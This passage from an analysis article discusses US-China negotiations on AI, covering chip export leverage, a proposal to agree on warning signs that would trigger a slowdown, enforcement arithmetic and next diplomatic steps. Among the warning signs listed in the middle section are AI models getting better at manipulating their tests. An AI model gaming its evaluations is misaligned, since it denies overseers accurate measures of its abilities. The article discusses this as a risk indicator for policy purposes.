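The threat is also less powerful than it was. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy, as it tries to build up its own supply, so an offer to sell more of them would not tempt Beijing much. China can also retaliate, which means throttling might lead to more throttling instead of a deal. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, and a suspended Chinese ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to come back into force later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces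 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### A pact that needs no trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries can restrain themselves without trusting each other or sharing values. They only need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) advises them to negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast to go.

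The governments would first agree on warning signs. Wagman's examples include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual jumps in computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching that ability. Wagman accepts that inspectors will never catch everything, but considers it enough if cheating is likely to be discovered and discovery brings serious consequences.

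How likely depends on what a cheat could gain. If a secret project is worth 10 to a country when it succeeds, and discovery costs it 30, cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery is above

10 / (10 + 30) = 25%.

If the prize is a decisive superintelligence worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 97%. The pact is therefore much easier to enforce early, when breaking it would gain a country only a few months. This supports Wagman's idea of braking early, before a dangerous ability exists.

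Some of the warning signs may already have appeared. Given METR's November report on AI's role in research at Anthropic, a strict reading of Wagman's list might require the company to slow down now. Chinese developers some months behind could then continue until they saw the same sign themselves.

A warning in one country could instead apply the brake in both. China would then worry that America might declare an emergency whenever it wanted to freeze its lead, so someone independent, whom both countries accept, would have to judge the evidence. Wagman's plan still needs less trust than a treaty based on shared principles.

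### Have the summits reached the limit?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead.

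A president who feels far ahead can safely talk but has little reason to give anything up, and a rival who expects to catch up has little reason to accept a limit.

The guardrails Trump announced in November are weak evidence against McGuire. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add any. He changed his position as technology outages grew at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But at the Shenzhen summit he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". McGuire's limit still holds until the guardrails have some content.

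That limit may not be fixed, though. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban treaty that August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. A serious AI accident could change what Washington and Beijing are willing to sign, if each believes it was an accident. That might be the main reason the incident channel matters.

### What each government would have to do next

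Washington would have to decide whether it is willing to limit its own companies. A slowdown would need a law or a version of the accord with a real restriction, such as a pause after a specified test result. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Trump would have to drop his promise not to slow down. He would also have to say which chip controls he would ease in return for Chinese limits, and when.

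Beijing would have to name terms it would accept. On 28 September its foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, Xinhua reported. That statement doesn't commit Chinese developers to anything. A stronger offer would be to hold back a leading Chinese model that failed an agreed test, if America did the same with its own models. China would also have to let foreigners check how its largest data centres use their chips.

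Both governments could start with easier steps. At the Miami summit they could publish a definition of an incident, name the offices at each end of the channel and set a date for it to open. They could then rehearse with an invented accident and time how long a warning takes to get from a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to the other country's capital. If they cannot manage that in 2027, a slowdown is very unlikely. The first sign that one was becoming likely would be a numerical threshold in the "joint guardrails", either an amount of computing power or a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, at which developers in both countries had to stop.
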